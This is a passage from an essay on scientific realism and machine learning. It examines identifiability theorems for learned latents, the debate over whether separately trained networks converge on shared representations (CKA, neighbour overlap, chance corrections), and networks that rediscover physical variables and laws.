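Natural photographs don come with a list of true latents, so Klindt and colleagues could test only one consequence of the theory on them, which is that simple probes should be able to read labelled factors of variation. Averaged over nine factors, probes were 67.7 per cent accurate on a LeJEPA network, compared with 58.9 per cent on DINO, another method trained on the same images, and 65.6 per cent on its successor DINOv2, which had far more training data. This counts in LeJEPA's favour as a method, but it is weak evidence that photographs come from a Gaussian world, because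 a network can make nine labelled factors easier to read without recovering everything that produced the picture.

### Finding the individual axes

Even perfect training recovers the latents only up to a rotation. With two latents, the network could output z₁ and z₂, or rotated mixtures of them, u₁ and u₂, with the same loss. Each output may therefore be a blend of every latent. The guarantee determines the space of states, but not which axes in it correspond to the individual latents.

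In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) use the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a knife to explain why this matters. If one output mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing that output also moves the knife. A controller that reads all the outputs could correct for this, but a simple one that acts on a single output couldn't.

No test on the distribution of the latents can find the right axes, because a standard Gaussian has no preferred direction. Zheng and colleagues instead look at how the observations depend on the latents. They call the set of observed variables that a latent affects its footprint. If one latent affects x₁ and x₂ and another affects x₂ and x₃, the two footprints have four entries in total. If the latents are mixed, each mixture affects all three observed variables, so the total rises to six. DSReg rotates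 the outputs to minimize this total.

| Footprints of two latents | Entries with the true axes | Entries after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} | 4 | 6 |
| {x₁} and {x₁, x₂} | 3 | 4 |
| {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₂} | 4 | 4 |

Zheng and colleagues prove that if the conditions of the recovery theorem hold and no two latents have the same footprint, the smallest total determines the latents except for their order and signs. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another, as when lighting affects every pixel and an object affects only some. Earlier sparsity conditions excluded that case.

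Another necessary assumption is that influences don't cancel. Let x₁ = z₁ + z₂, x₂ = z₁ − z₂ and x₃ = z₁. The footprints of z₁ and z₂ differ and have five entries in total. But the mixtures u₁ = z₁ − z₂ and u₂ = z₁ + z₂ have only four, because u₂ alone determines x₁ and u₁ alone determines x₂, so DSReg would choose the mixtures. The assumption rules this out by requiring that the latents behind any one observed variable affect it in sufficiently different ways as the state changes. A linear g violates this requirement whenever an observed variable depends on more than one latent.

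In practice, DSReg estimates the influences by fitting local linear models around sample points, and minimises the sum of their absolute sizes instead of counting entries. The exact theorem doesn't cover this version. In the experiments, it recovered individual latents almost perfectly when their footprints differed, even when one contained another. When two footprints were the same, it recovered the plane the two latents span but not the separate axes, as the theory predicts. On networks trained from images, it matched a rotation the researchers fitted using the true latents. All the data were simulated or rendered, and nobody has yet tried the method on a physical robot.

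The requirement that footprints be distinct may be hard to meet, because a latent's footprint includes every pixel it *ever* affects. If the cup and the knife can both move anywhere on the table, both footprints may cover the whole picture, in which case the theorem no longer applies. The practical version might still separate them, since each object affects only a few pixels at any moment. Footprints also depend on how the data is recorded. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves that extend across all of it, so even a small object usually changes the strength of nearly every wave. The axes that DSReg selects are therefore privileged relative to a choice of observed variables, and scientists would need a reason to prefer pixels to waves.

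### A learner that prefers simple functions

Assumptions about the learner can also reduce the possibilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inductive bias towards simple functions could select among descriptions that the data leave open.

To define simplicity exactly, Zhang and colleagues treat all variables as strings of +1s and −1s, since computers store everything in bits. Every function of such variables is a sum of products of them, and its degree is the largest number of variables in any one product. For example, z₁ has degree 1 and z₁z₂ has degree 2. An idealised learner chooses the representation, and the functions that solve each task from it, to minimise the sum of their degrees.

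If two latents z₁ and z₂ each take the values ±1, the rival representation (z₁, z₁z₂) loses no information, because multiplying its entries gives z₂. The task "output z₂" has degree 1 in the true latents and degree 2 in the rival, and the degrees are reversed for the task "output z₁z₂". Zhang and colleagues prove that if tasks are drawn at random from all possible functions of the latents, their average degree becomes the same under every invertible representation as the number of tasks grows. A bias toward low degree then cannot favor the true latents.

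The result changes if simple tasks are a little more common. In the main theorem, each task is a random function up to a maximum degree that is itself drawn at random, with a nonzero probability for every degree from 1 to the number of latents. As the number of tasks grows, the simplest representation becomes the true latents, up to their order and signs. A single task isn't enough, because solving it directly is never more complex than building a representation first.

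The theorem requires some tasks of degree 1, whose answers nearly give the latents directly. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that these tasks are unnecessary in many cases. The network's design also matters, because a function that is simple for one architecture may be complicated for another, and if the measure of simplicity is unsuitable, the simplest representation can be wrong. In a small experiment on continuous data, Zhang and colleagues fitted networks to quadratic and cubic curves. Standard networks predicted poorly outside the training range. Replacing the activation functions in half of the units with ones that output the unit's summed input or its square greatly reduced the error.

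The theorem also raises the question of which variables should be called true. The learner finds the variables that make its tasks simple, so if most tasks were simple in terms of z₁ and z₁z₂, it would recover those instead. A realist who follows Lewis could say that making tasks simple is a good sign that a variable is a natural property. An instrumentalist could accept the theorem and conclude only that the variables are convenient.

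### Which assumptions could observation test?

The theorems give the realist uniqueness, which the no-miracles argument could not. If the world satisfies the theorems' assumptions and training reaches its optimum, every successful network has the same latents up to a stated transformation. But this conclusion is only as well supported as the assumptions about the world, and observation can test some of those much better than others.

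Stationarity is the easiest assumption to check, by comparing the distribution of first views with that of second views. Other assumptions can be checked using the trained network's outputs. According to the recovery theorem, an optimal network's next output should be ρ times its present output plus Gaussian noise of the same size in every direction. Finding that single outputs have a Gaussian distribution is little evidence for the assumptions, because training forces that distribution. But training doesn't force the relation between successive outputs, so if that relation fails, either the assumptions are wrong or the training fell short.

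Passing the test doesn't show that the latents are Gaussian, though. Suppose the quantity in the world is a brightness w, and its logarithm z follows the Gaussian process. A network that recovers z would pass every test. Described in terms of w, the same world has noise that multiplies instead of adding:

w′ = wᵖ × (a random factor), with exponent p = ρ.

The two descriptions predict the same pictures and sequences. Assuming additive noise selects the logarithm, but no picture could show that the logarithm is what really exists. Someone who knows log w also knows w, so a realist who cares more about the quantity than its scale has lost nothing. Klindt and colleagues say that observation alone cannot reveal whether the latents are Gaussian. They argue that choosing a Gaussian assumes the least for a given mean and variance, and that quantities made up of many small parts tend to be Gaussian,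 but they call these points arguments rather than evidence.

The data also cannot establish whether the original latents are independent. If two latents are correlated Gaussians that fade at a common rate, some linear combinations of them are independent and produce the same data. The network recovers those combinations, and its outputs do not show that the original latents were correlated.

Zheng and colleagues propose a check for cancellation, based on whether the latents behind each observed variable influence it in different ways. It would catch the three-variable example, because x₃ depends on both of the chosen mixtures in fixed proportion. Without x₃, only x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂ remain, and DSReg finds two mixtures, each with its own observed variable, that pass the check. This answer is wrong if z₁ and z₂ are the true latents but right if the mixtures u₁ and u₂ are, and the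 data are the same in both cases. Someone who could move one thing at a time, such as the cup without the knife, would have another kind of evidence, and some theorems about causal models depend on such interventions.

So observation can refute some of these assumptions, but if they pass, we learn only that *some* description satisfying them fits the data. This is less than a traditional realist wants, but it suits a structuralist better because the recovery theorem specifies which relations matter. Rotations preserve distances and angles, so the network and the latents share the same geometry. That geometry still depends on the training data, because the theory measures each latent in units of its spread in that data. If the same arm had moved one joint less during training, the same small turn of that joint would count as a longer distance.

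Researchers can test one prediction without access to the latents by comparing two networks trained on the same world. If both reach the optimum, the outputs of one must be a rotation of the outputs of the other. A match would not show whether both had found the brightness or its logarithm, but a clear mismatch would show that at least one had not reached the description the theorem guarantees, or that the world did not meet the theorem's assumptions.

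## What it shows when separately trained networks come to resemble each other

The theorems in the last section predict that two networks trained on the same world will match, up to a rotation, if that world meets certain assumptions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes further, proposing that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, such as photographs and text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover what casts them.

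If this is right, it helps the realist. The no-miracles argument gave no reason to prefer one successful network over its rivals, but there would be fewer rivals if capable networks all ended up with the same description. However, networks can also agree because they share a mistake.

### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues compare networks by which inputs each one represents as similar. A network turns each photograph into a vector, and the inner product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) measures how similar the network's representations of the two photographs are. The table of all these similarities is the network's kernel. Rotating all the vectors together leaves the kernel unchanged, so networks that differ only by a rotation count as identical.

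Huh and colleagues compare a vision network with a language network using captioned photographs. For each photograph, they find the ten others that the vision network places nearest to it. They also find the ten captions that the language network places nearest to that photograph's caption, and count how many of these belong to the ten photographs. The score is the fraction that match, averaged over all the photographs. This avoids Newman's objection because the data fix in advance which caption goes with which photograph.

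Among 78 vision networks, those that solved more tasks in a standard set of tests also agreed more with each other. On 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision networks, although they had learned from text alone. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, which means that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

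"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions. Adding tasks is a good way to rule out local rivals and coarsenings, because they may fail a new task. It can't rule out reformulations, which solve every task equally well.

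### What the networks would converge on

Huh and colleagues also derive a possible endpoint for one family of networks, contrastive learners. A contrastive learner is trained to tell whether two observations come from nearby moments or were drawn independently of each other. Half of the pairs it sees are of each kind.

Let P(x, y) be the probability that a pair from nearby moments consists of x and then y. An independent pair consists of x and then y with probability P(x)P(y). The best possible odds that the pair came from nearby moments are therefore P(x, y) divided by P(x)P(y). If the learner expresses the logarithm of these odds as the inner product of two vectors, then its ideal kernel, up to a constant, is

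K(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))].

Suppose dogs make up 0.2 of all observations and balls another 0.2, and that a nearby pair is a dog followed by a ball with probability 0.1. Independent draws would give 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The ratio is 2.5, so this entry of the kernel is log 2.5, or about 0.92. Pairs that occur together as often as chance predicts get 0, and pairs that occur together less often than that get negative values.

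Now suppose each event produces exactly one photograph and one caption, and either one is enough to identify the event. Photographs of dogs and balls then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding captions, so an ideal vision network and an ideal language network both assign this pair 0.92. Every other entry in their kernels also matches, so the distances between inputs are the same in both networks, which can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

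This step assumes that observations preserve all the information about the world, which they rarely do. For example, captions might call both balls and dolls "toys". Suppose dolls make up another 0.2 of observations, and the probability of observing a dog and then a doll is 0.02. The vision network has two entries, 0.92 for dog and ball and log 0.5 = −0.69 for dog and doll. The language network has only one entry, for dog and toy, which is log(0.12 / (0.2 × 0.4)) = log 1.5 = 0.41. The kernels no longer match because the captions merge objects that the photographs distinguish.

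Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suggest that shared information limits how far two networks can agree, and found that more detailed captions increased agreement. Photographs also lose information, since no picture can show that someone believes in freedom of speech.

Even in the idealised world, the shared kernel depends on how often observations occur near each other but not on their order, so a film and the same film played backwards have the same kernel. A network could match it perfectly without learning whether glasses shatter or reassemble themselves. Huh and colleagues also say that an "event" can be just a label for observations, with no further physical meaning. On that reading, an instrumentalist could accept the whole derivation.

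The logarithm in the formula also depends on the training objective. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analyse a small mathematical model in which a second contrastive objective produces the ratio itself, apart from scaling, instead of its logarithm. Networks trained with the two objectives eventually rank the distances between inputs in the same order, but the distances themselves never match. In simulations with eight test inputs, none of 96 pairs of networks had the same full ranking with up to about 270 million training examples, while 94 did with 17 billion. The distances still differed with a trillion. This is the same problem as with brightness and its logarithm, except that here the training objective determines the scale.

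### Neighbours and overall arrangement

Shared neighbours reveal little about how a network arranges its inputs as a whole. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all the similarities at once. It shifts each network's vectors so that their average is zero, computes the kernels K and L, and then calculates

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums cover all pairs of inputs. The result is 1 if one kernel is a multiple of the other.

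The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose two networks each place six inputs on a line:

| | Cat | Kitten | Car | Lorry | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so they get a perfect score of 1 when only the nearest neighbour is compared. But network A puts vehicles between animals and fruit, while network B puts animals in the middle, and their CKA is 0.25.

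### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA tends to be higher for larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of entries in each vector. If two unrelated networks each output 128 random numbers for each of 1,024 inputs, their CKA is about 0.11. With 1,024 random numbers per input, it is about 0.5. The effect is smaller in real networks, because their outputs vary along fewer directions. The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could score high by chance. Width affects neighbour overlap much less, because the overlap expected by chance depends only on the number of neighbours and inputs.

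To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions randomly among the photographs and recompute the highest score over all pairs of layers. They repeat this many times and set c to the value that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s then becomes (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images as Huh and colleagues. It reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the distances between those neighbours did not become more similar. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on local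 neighbourhoods. Networks A and B would be an extreme example of this.

Shi and colleagues reply that the correction itself can remove a real trend. Suppose a small model has a highest CKA of 0.5 and a shuffled threshold of 0.3, while a larger model has 0.6 and 0.45. The raw score rises with size, but the corrected score falls from 0.29 to 0.27. The threshold follows whichever pair of layers has the highest chance level, which need not be the pair that produced the real score. When Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models, the correction had very different effects:

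| Family | Correlation of CKA with model size, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared layers at a fixed depth instead, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

That seems right, but it doesn't restore the original claim. Two of the families include only three sizes of model, too few for a statistically significant trend. The fixed-depth results also depend on Huh and colleagues' choice to clip extreme values before comparing vectors. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at middle depth went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the trend that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction can depend on clipping.

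### Trees and larger collections

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that neighbour overlap differs from CKA in two ways at once, since it is local rather than global and uses only which inputs are related, not their numerical similarities. The paper therefore adds a global measure that does not compare distances. It draws each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two trees share. This overlap also grew with model size after correction. Across the 204 pairs of models, its correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.97.

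You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared link if the two networks disagreed about its length. At one moderate setting, a 10 per cent difference in length reduced a link's weight to about 0.39. Average agreement fell to 39 per cent of its original value for neighbours and 35 per cent for trees. Some fall was inevitable, but agreement also grew less with model size as the test became stricter. They conclude that networks converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

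The spanning trees are weaker evidence of global agreement than they appear, because every tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Networks A and B share three of their five links (cat–kitten, car–lorry and apple–pear), but none of the links between these three groups. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links in real models. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance predicts, but with no clear trend by size.

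Measured agreement also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) notes that among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour may not be very similar. With millions of images, a vision network's nearest neighbour for a car can be a car in the same pose, while a language model's is a caption about the same model of car. When the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one shared neighbour per item to about one for every twelve items. Agreement stayed stable only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection. The paper concludes that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently, as one would expect under the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis.

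Shi and colleagues point out that picking ten neighbours from 15 million is a much finer test than picking ten from 1,024, so the fall is at least partly due to the change of scale. This explains the two results without contradicting Koepke and colleagues' conclusion, because two networks with the same representation would agree at every scale.

### Objects and their attributes

Why would networks agree about neighbours but not distances? Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that networks share a record of which objects have which attributes. A cat and a kitten are both furry animals, for instance. In their model, the vector for an object X is

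f(X) = A (Z(X) ⊙ M) + η.

Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes X has, and is the same for every network. M gives each attribute a weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A assigns each attribute a direction in the network's space, and η is the error. If the error is small and the directions are nearly at right angles to each other, objects that share many attributes are neighbours in every network. Networks can still weight the attributes differently, which changes the distances between objects.

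To test this, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions. The rewritten vectors typically agreed more across models than the originals did. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. This is consistent with an error proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, so that a word four times as common has half the error.

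In the model, wider networks could also look more alike because they have more room to keep the attributes' directions at right angles, which reduces interference between attributes. Some of the growth in similarity with width could therefore be real. But the model assumes a list of attributes, and the experiments can't show where that list comes from. It could consist of natural properties in Lewis's sense, or of the distinctions people usually mention when they write.

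### What shared states are about

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that no amount of agreement between networks determines what their states represent. They start from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose dogs usually put a network into a certain state, but a horse in poor light does too. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse caused an error. But the state is equally well correlated with "dog, or horse in poor light", and on that interpretation there was no error. A second network that reacts the same way doesn't help us choose between the two interpretations.

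According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. In the classical version, evolution provides the function. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is a difficult case for this version. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person, whose brain works normally but has no evolutionary history, so its states would represent nothing. Nicholas Shea replies that learning and feedback can also provide functions, so Swampman's states would come to represent things as he interacted with the world. The states of trained networks could acquire functions in the same way. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what the rest of a network does with a state, which is close to Harding's requirement that the system use the information.

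This objection is strong against the claim that matching kernels reveal the structure of reality. Two networks trained on the skin-lesion photographs could agree perfectly because both track rulers. The objection is weaker against the more modest claim that the networks share a statistical model, as Landau and Keren allow. Landau and Keren also seem mistaken in citing Gröger and colleagues' correction as a practical case of the disjunction problem. Shuffling captions tests whether two networks are related at all, and the two ruler-tracking networks would pass easily.

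In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that separately trained systems share a structure of meaning but reject the Platonic explanation. Some of their best evidence comes from "blind matching", in which researchers match pictures to words using only the pattern of similarities within each group. In a small test with ten categories, this method was up to 100 per cent accurate. A larger version correctly classified 51 per cent of the images in a standard test set, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They suggest that the shared structure could come from the algorithms that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth.

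The last of these threatens realism less than the other two, because a description can be correct about Earth without being universal. But it limits what agreement can show about new conditions. Suppose many networks learn to predict a pendulum's period from its length, using only pendulums on Earth. They could all agree and be right about Earth, yet predict periods about 2.5 times too short for the Moon, where gravity is about six times weaker.

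### Four explanations

Separately trained networks might resemble each other because they represent the same reality, learned from similar data, have similar designs and training, or inherited the same human categories. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results when researchers change one factor at a time.

| Source of agreement | A change that should reduce agreement |
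|---|---|
| Shared reality | Train the networks on worlds with different laws |
| Shared data | Give each network a separate sample with different accidental patterns |
| Shared design or training | Use different architectures, objectives or training procedures |
| Shared human categories | Use data that people neither selected nor described |

Agreement between separately trained networks is good evidence that they have learned the right law only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose a network trained on small pendulum swings has a 70 per cent chance of learning the sine law and a 30 per cent chance of learning the linear law. If two networks learn independently and agree, the chance that both have learned the sine law is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent. If their shared design always makes them learn the same law, the chance stays at 70 per cent.

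The evidence about data is mixed. In a 2015 experiment cited by Huh and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a simple trained map, a technique called stitching. One network had learned from photographs of objects and the other from photographs of places, yet the combination worked well. The networks therefore don't need to see the same images to develop compatible states, but the compatibility may still come from something the two datasets shared, since people had taken and labelled both sets of photographs.

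Shi and colleagues' measurements suggest that training conditions matter for finer details. They increased the number of test images and tracked the overlap between ten neighbours. For every tenfold increase, the overlap fell by about 2 per cent between copies of one language model trained from different random starts, 38 per cent between different vision models, and 73 per cent between vision and language models. All these networks learned about the same world, so shared reality can't explain why some agreed so much better than others. (Part of the difference between vision and language models must come from the captions, which leave out much of what the images show.)

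Training procedure can matter even when everything else is the same. In another of Shi and colleagues' experiments, simple linear networks learned to compress and reconstruct data. Under plain gradient descent, no pair of runs agreed closely on neighbours or distances, even in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards. The penalty had selected one of many equally accurate reformulations of the same world. But when more realistic image networks were trained on 250,000 images without weight decay, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours, contrary to the prediction Shi and colleagues had recorded in advance. The result for linear networks therefore probably exaggerates how much training procedure matters in practice.

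Human categories are the hardest explanation to rule out. Huh and colleagues admit that researchers often try to build systems that resemble human intelligence, which could cause convergence. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes testing their hypothesis by checking whether larger and more capable models match human brain activity more closely. A positive result would fit the hypothesis, but it would fit the explanation from human categories equally well, because language models learn from text written by people.

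Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on world models in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a pile of loose grains. Every predictor had the same design, data and objective, but received images through a different pretrained vision network. Predictors whose vision network was one of three kinds of transformer, a common modern architecture, generally became more alike during training. For several pairs, a simple trained map could also connect the layers of one predictor to those of the other while preserving most of their ability to plan. The predictor that used a ResNet, an older design, showed no clear convergence.

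The predictors' similarity seems to come at least partly from learning to predict the same environment, not just from their vision networks. It usually dropped when training began and then often recovered, and the recovery didn't generally make the predictors more like their own vision networks. The ResNet result suggests that architecture matters too, but the ResNet predictor was also the worst at most tasks, and Huh and colleagues expect weak networks to differ. In the maze, however, the ResNet predictor succeeded 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than one of the transformer-based predictors, at 72 per cent, but was still the least similar to the reference model. That transformer belonged to the same family as the reference, so their similarity could come from shared pretraining as well as architecture.

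To separate all four explanations, researchers could simulate a world and give each network its own recordings of it, with a different accidental pattern planted in each set. Some networks would receive images and others echoes, and none would receive human labels or start from a network trained on human photographs. The researchers would also vary the architectures and objectives, and train a comparison group on a world with different laws. If agreement survived every change except the change in laws, shared reality would be the best explanation. None of the studies above combines these changes. Li and colleagues varied only the vision network, and Shi and colleagues varied the objective and training procedure in much simpler settings.

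The researchers would also have to test the networks on cases outside the recordings. If every recording showed only small swings of a pendulum, the networks might all learn the linear law, and changing the strength of gravity would change their predictions just as it would if they had learned the sine law.

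## What networks learn when the true law is known

Comparing networks can't reveal a mistake they all share. Researchers who simulate their own data have a better check, because they know the law behind the data and can look for it in the network. Most of these experiments use springs, pendulums or planets, whose equations fit on one line.

### Finding the variables

SciNet, one of the first such networks, dates from 2018. It is modelled on a physicist who summarises an experiment in a few numbers and answers questions using only those numbers (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020, *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*). One part of SciNet compresses the observations into a few latent numbers. Another part receives only those numbers and a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a later time, and answers it. Training also encourages the latent numbers to be statistically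 independent. For a damped pendulum, SciNet had three latent numbers available and stored the frequency in one, the damping in another and nothing in the third. For two colliding particles, it had one latent number available and used it to store their total angular momentum. This is a coarsening, since many motions share the same total angular momentum, but it was enough to answer the experiment's questions.

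Another test resembles Copernicus's problem. SciNet received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. Iten and colleagues allowed each latent number to change only by a constant amount each week. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes reverses direction, so no constant works for its angle. Seen from the Sun, Earth advances about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars about 3.7, always in the same direction. SciNet learned linear combinations of these two Sun-centred angles, which are reformulations of them. Such combinations meet the constraint as well as the angles themselves do, because the sum of the angles advances by a constant 10.6 degrees a week and their difference by 3.2.

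The simulation that SciNet learned from used circular orbits, on which the Sun-centred angle advances steadily. The real orbit of Mars is an ellipse, and the planet's angle runs up to about 11 degrees ahead of or behind a steady rate. Astronomers calculate a quantity that does advance steadily, called the mean anomaly, but it is not the angle anyone would see from the Sun. With real orbits, the same rule would therefore have favoured a different variable, so the result does not show that SciNet discovered what the planets really do. Iten and colleagues accept that what makes a representation good is a choice physicists have to make, not a property of the system.

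In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a network on video to predict the next two frames from the last two. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers, but a pendulum's state needs only two, such as its angle and angular velocity. They then estimated how many independent variables the network's internal states used, based on how quickly the number of neighbouring states grows with distance. Doubling the distance from a given state multiplies the number of neighbours within it by four if the states fill two dimensions, and by sixteen if they fill four. Chen and colleagues rounded the estimates to the nearest even number, on the grounds that positions and velocities come in pairs. With this rounding, the method gave the correct two variables for a single pendulum, four for a double one and six for an elastic double one. Another network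 then compressed the states into that many variables.

Long predictions made through these few variables stayed stable, whereas predictions made through thousands of variables often became blurred. The two variables for the single pendulum are roughly a reformulation of the textbook pair. They contain the angle in a scrambled form, since a small extra network, given labels for 30 per cent of the data, could work it out from them with an error of about 6 degrees.

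Chen and colleagues point out that no set of state variables is unique, but the alternative set they suggest for a pendulum, its kinetic and potential energies, doesn't quite work. The two energies are the same whether the weight is on the left or the right, and whether it is rising or falling, so the pair is a coarsening that merges four different states into one. The energies also can't predict their own next values, because those depend on whether the weight is rising or falling.

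In later work, *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) rewarded a similar network for finding variables that change smoothly over time and follow a simple rule. The resulting variables correlated more strongly with those that human scientists use. The experiment shows only that people share this preference for smoothness and simplicity. It does not show that these properties are signs of truth, as a realist might claim.

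### Do two networks find the same mechanics?

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, supplied the variables and looked at which laws their networks learned. For each physical system, a small network learns a function S of position x and velocity y. A final layer, shared by all the systems, calculates the acceleration from x, y and the derivatives of S. S_x is the rate at which S changes with x, and S_xx is the rate at which S_x changes with x. The layer can combine 172 candidate terms, each a product of up to three factors. These include the terms needed for both Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics.

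The simplest system was a weight on a spring, whose acceleration is −x in suitable units. A single term would have been enough, but the final layer had 42 significant weights, the number needed to make up 99 per cent of its total weight. This happened because many of the terms are equal. If S is the energy, ½x² + ½y², then S_x equals x, and S_xx times x also equals x because S_xx equals 1. Any mixture of such terms whose coefficients add up to −1 gives −x, and for the spring, all these mixtures are ways of writing the same law.

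The terms S_x and x times S_xx differ for a pendulum. If S is the pendulum's energy, ½y² + 1 − cos x, the first term is sin x and the second is x cos x, which are 0.84 and 0.54 at one radian. Fu and colleagues therefore added new systems one at a time, 10,000 training steps apart, starting with the pendulum, then gravity, and then a spring whose weight moves close to the speed of light. In one network they followed closely, the number of significant terms for the original spring fell from 20 to 6.

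The results depended heavily on the random seed, which sets the initial weights. With one seed the network failed at the pendulum, with another at gravity, and with another at the fast spring. Some networks failed early and recovered as more systems were added. The order of training also affected which terms the network used. Most of the surviving terms contained x, which Fu and colleagues attribute to training on a spring first. When they began with harder systems, the network relied more on terms with S_x and y. Two networks could therefore end up with different terms even if they had trained on the same data by the end.

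Fu and colleagues nevertheless answer yes to the question in their title. They trained 50 networks on the same system and found that the main pattern in final-layer activity correlated strongly between networks. But they mention in their appendix that for the simple systems this pattern is mostly the correct acceleration. Networks that give the right answers will correlate in this way whatever terms they use, so the test mainly shows that they are all data-adequate.

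Hamiltonian mechanics adds kinetic and potential energy, while Lagrangian mechanics subtracts potential energy from kinetic, so Fu and colleagues checked whether the two energies entered S with the same sign or opposite signs. With only the spring or the pendulum, over 90 per cent of the networks used the same sign, as in the Hamiltonian form. From gravity onwards, the networks switched to opposite signs, as in the Lagrangian form.

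The experiment's design explains part of this. The inputs were position and velocity, but Hamilton's rule needs momentum. At low speeds, velocity and momentum are equal for a unit mass. At half the speed of light, the fast spring's weight accelerates at 65 per cent of the rate that Hamilton's rule gives when velocity is used in place of momentum. Fu and colleagues concede that their choice of coordinates "forbid[s]" an accurate Hamiltonian, and that the shift is therefore not very surprising. With these inputs, the two forms are local rivals that agree on slow systems. If momentum were available, they would be reformulations, leaving aside the dispute about whether the two kinds of mechanics are one theory.

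This doesn't explain why the shift began with gravity, where velocity and momentum were still equal. Accuracy can't explain it either, because S can be any function, so in one dimension the single term −S_x can match any acceleration. For the fast spring, S = ½x²(1 − y²)^(3/2) gives exactly the right acceleration. That S isn't the true energy, so a physicist wouldn't call the result Hamiltonian mechanics, but the one-term rule still fits. The one-dimensional systems therefore don't support the claim that Lagrangian dynamics are "the singular accurate family of descriptions", and whatever favoured Lagrangian dynamics in those systems came from training.

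The double pendulum is better evidence, because it has two angles and one S usually can't supply both accelerations so easily. There, the networks' activity could be converted into the Lagrangian terms with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. (R² is the share of variance explained, so 1 is a perfect fit.)

### A probe for inductive bias

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested networks without looking inside them. They reasoned that a network that has learned a world model should use that model when it learns something new from a few examples. Their inductive bias probe measures whether it does.

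Suppose a network has learned to predict legal moves along a line of five positions, starting from position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2. The experimenters give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network briefly on 100 labelled sequences. Then they see how it labels other sequences, and repeat the procedure with 100 different random labellings.

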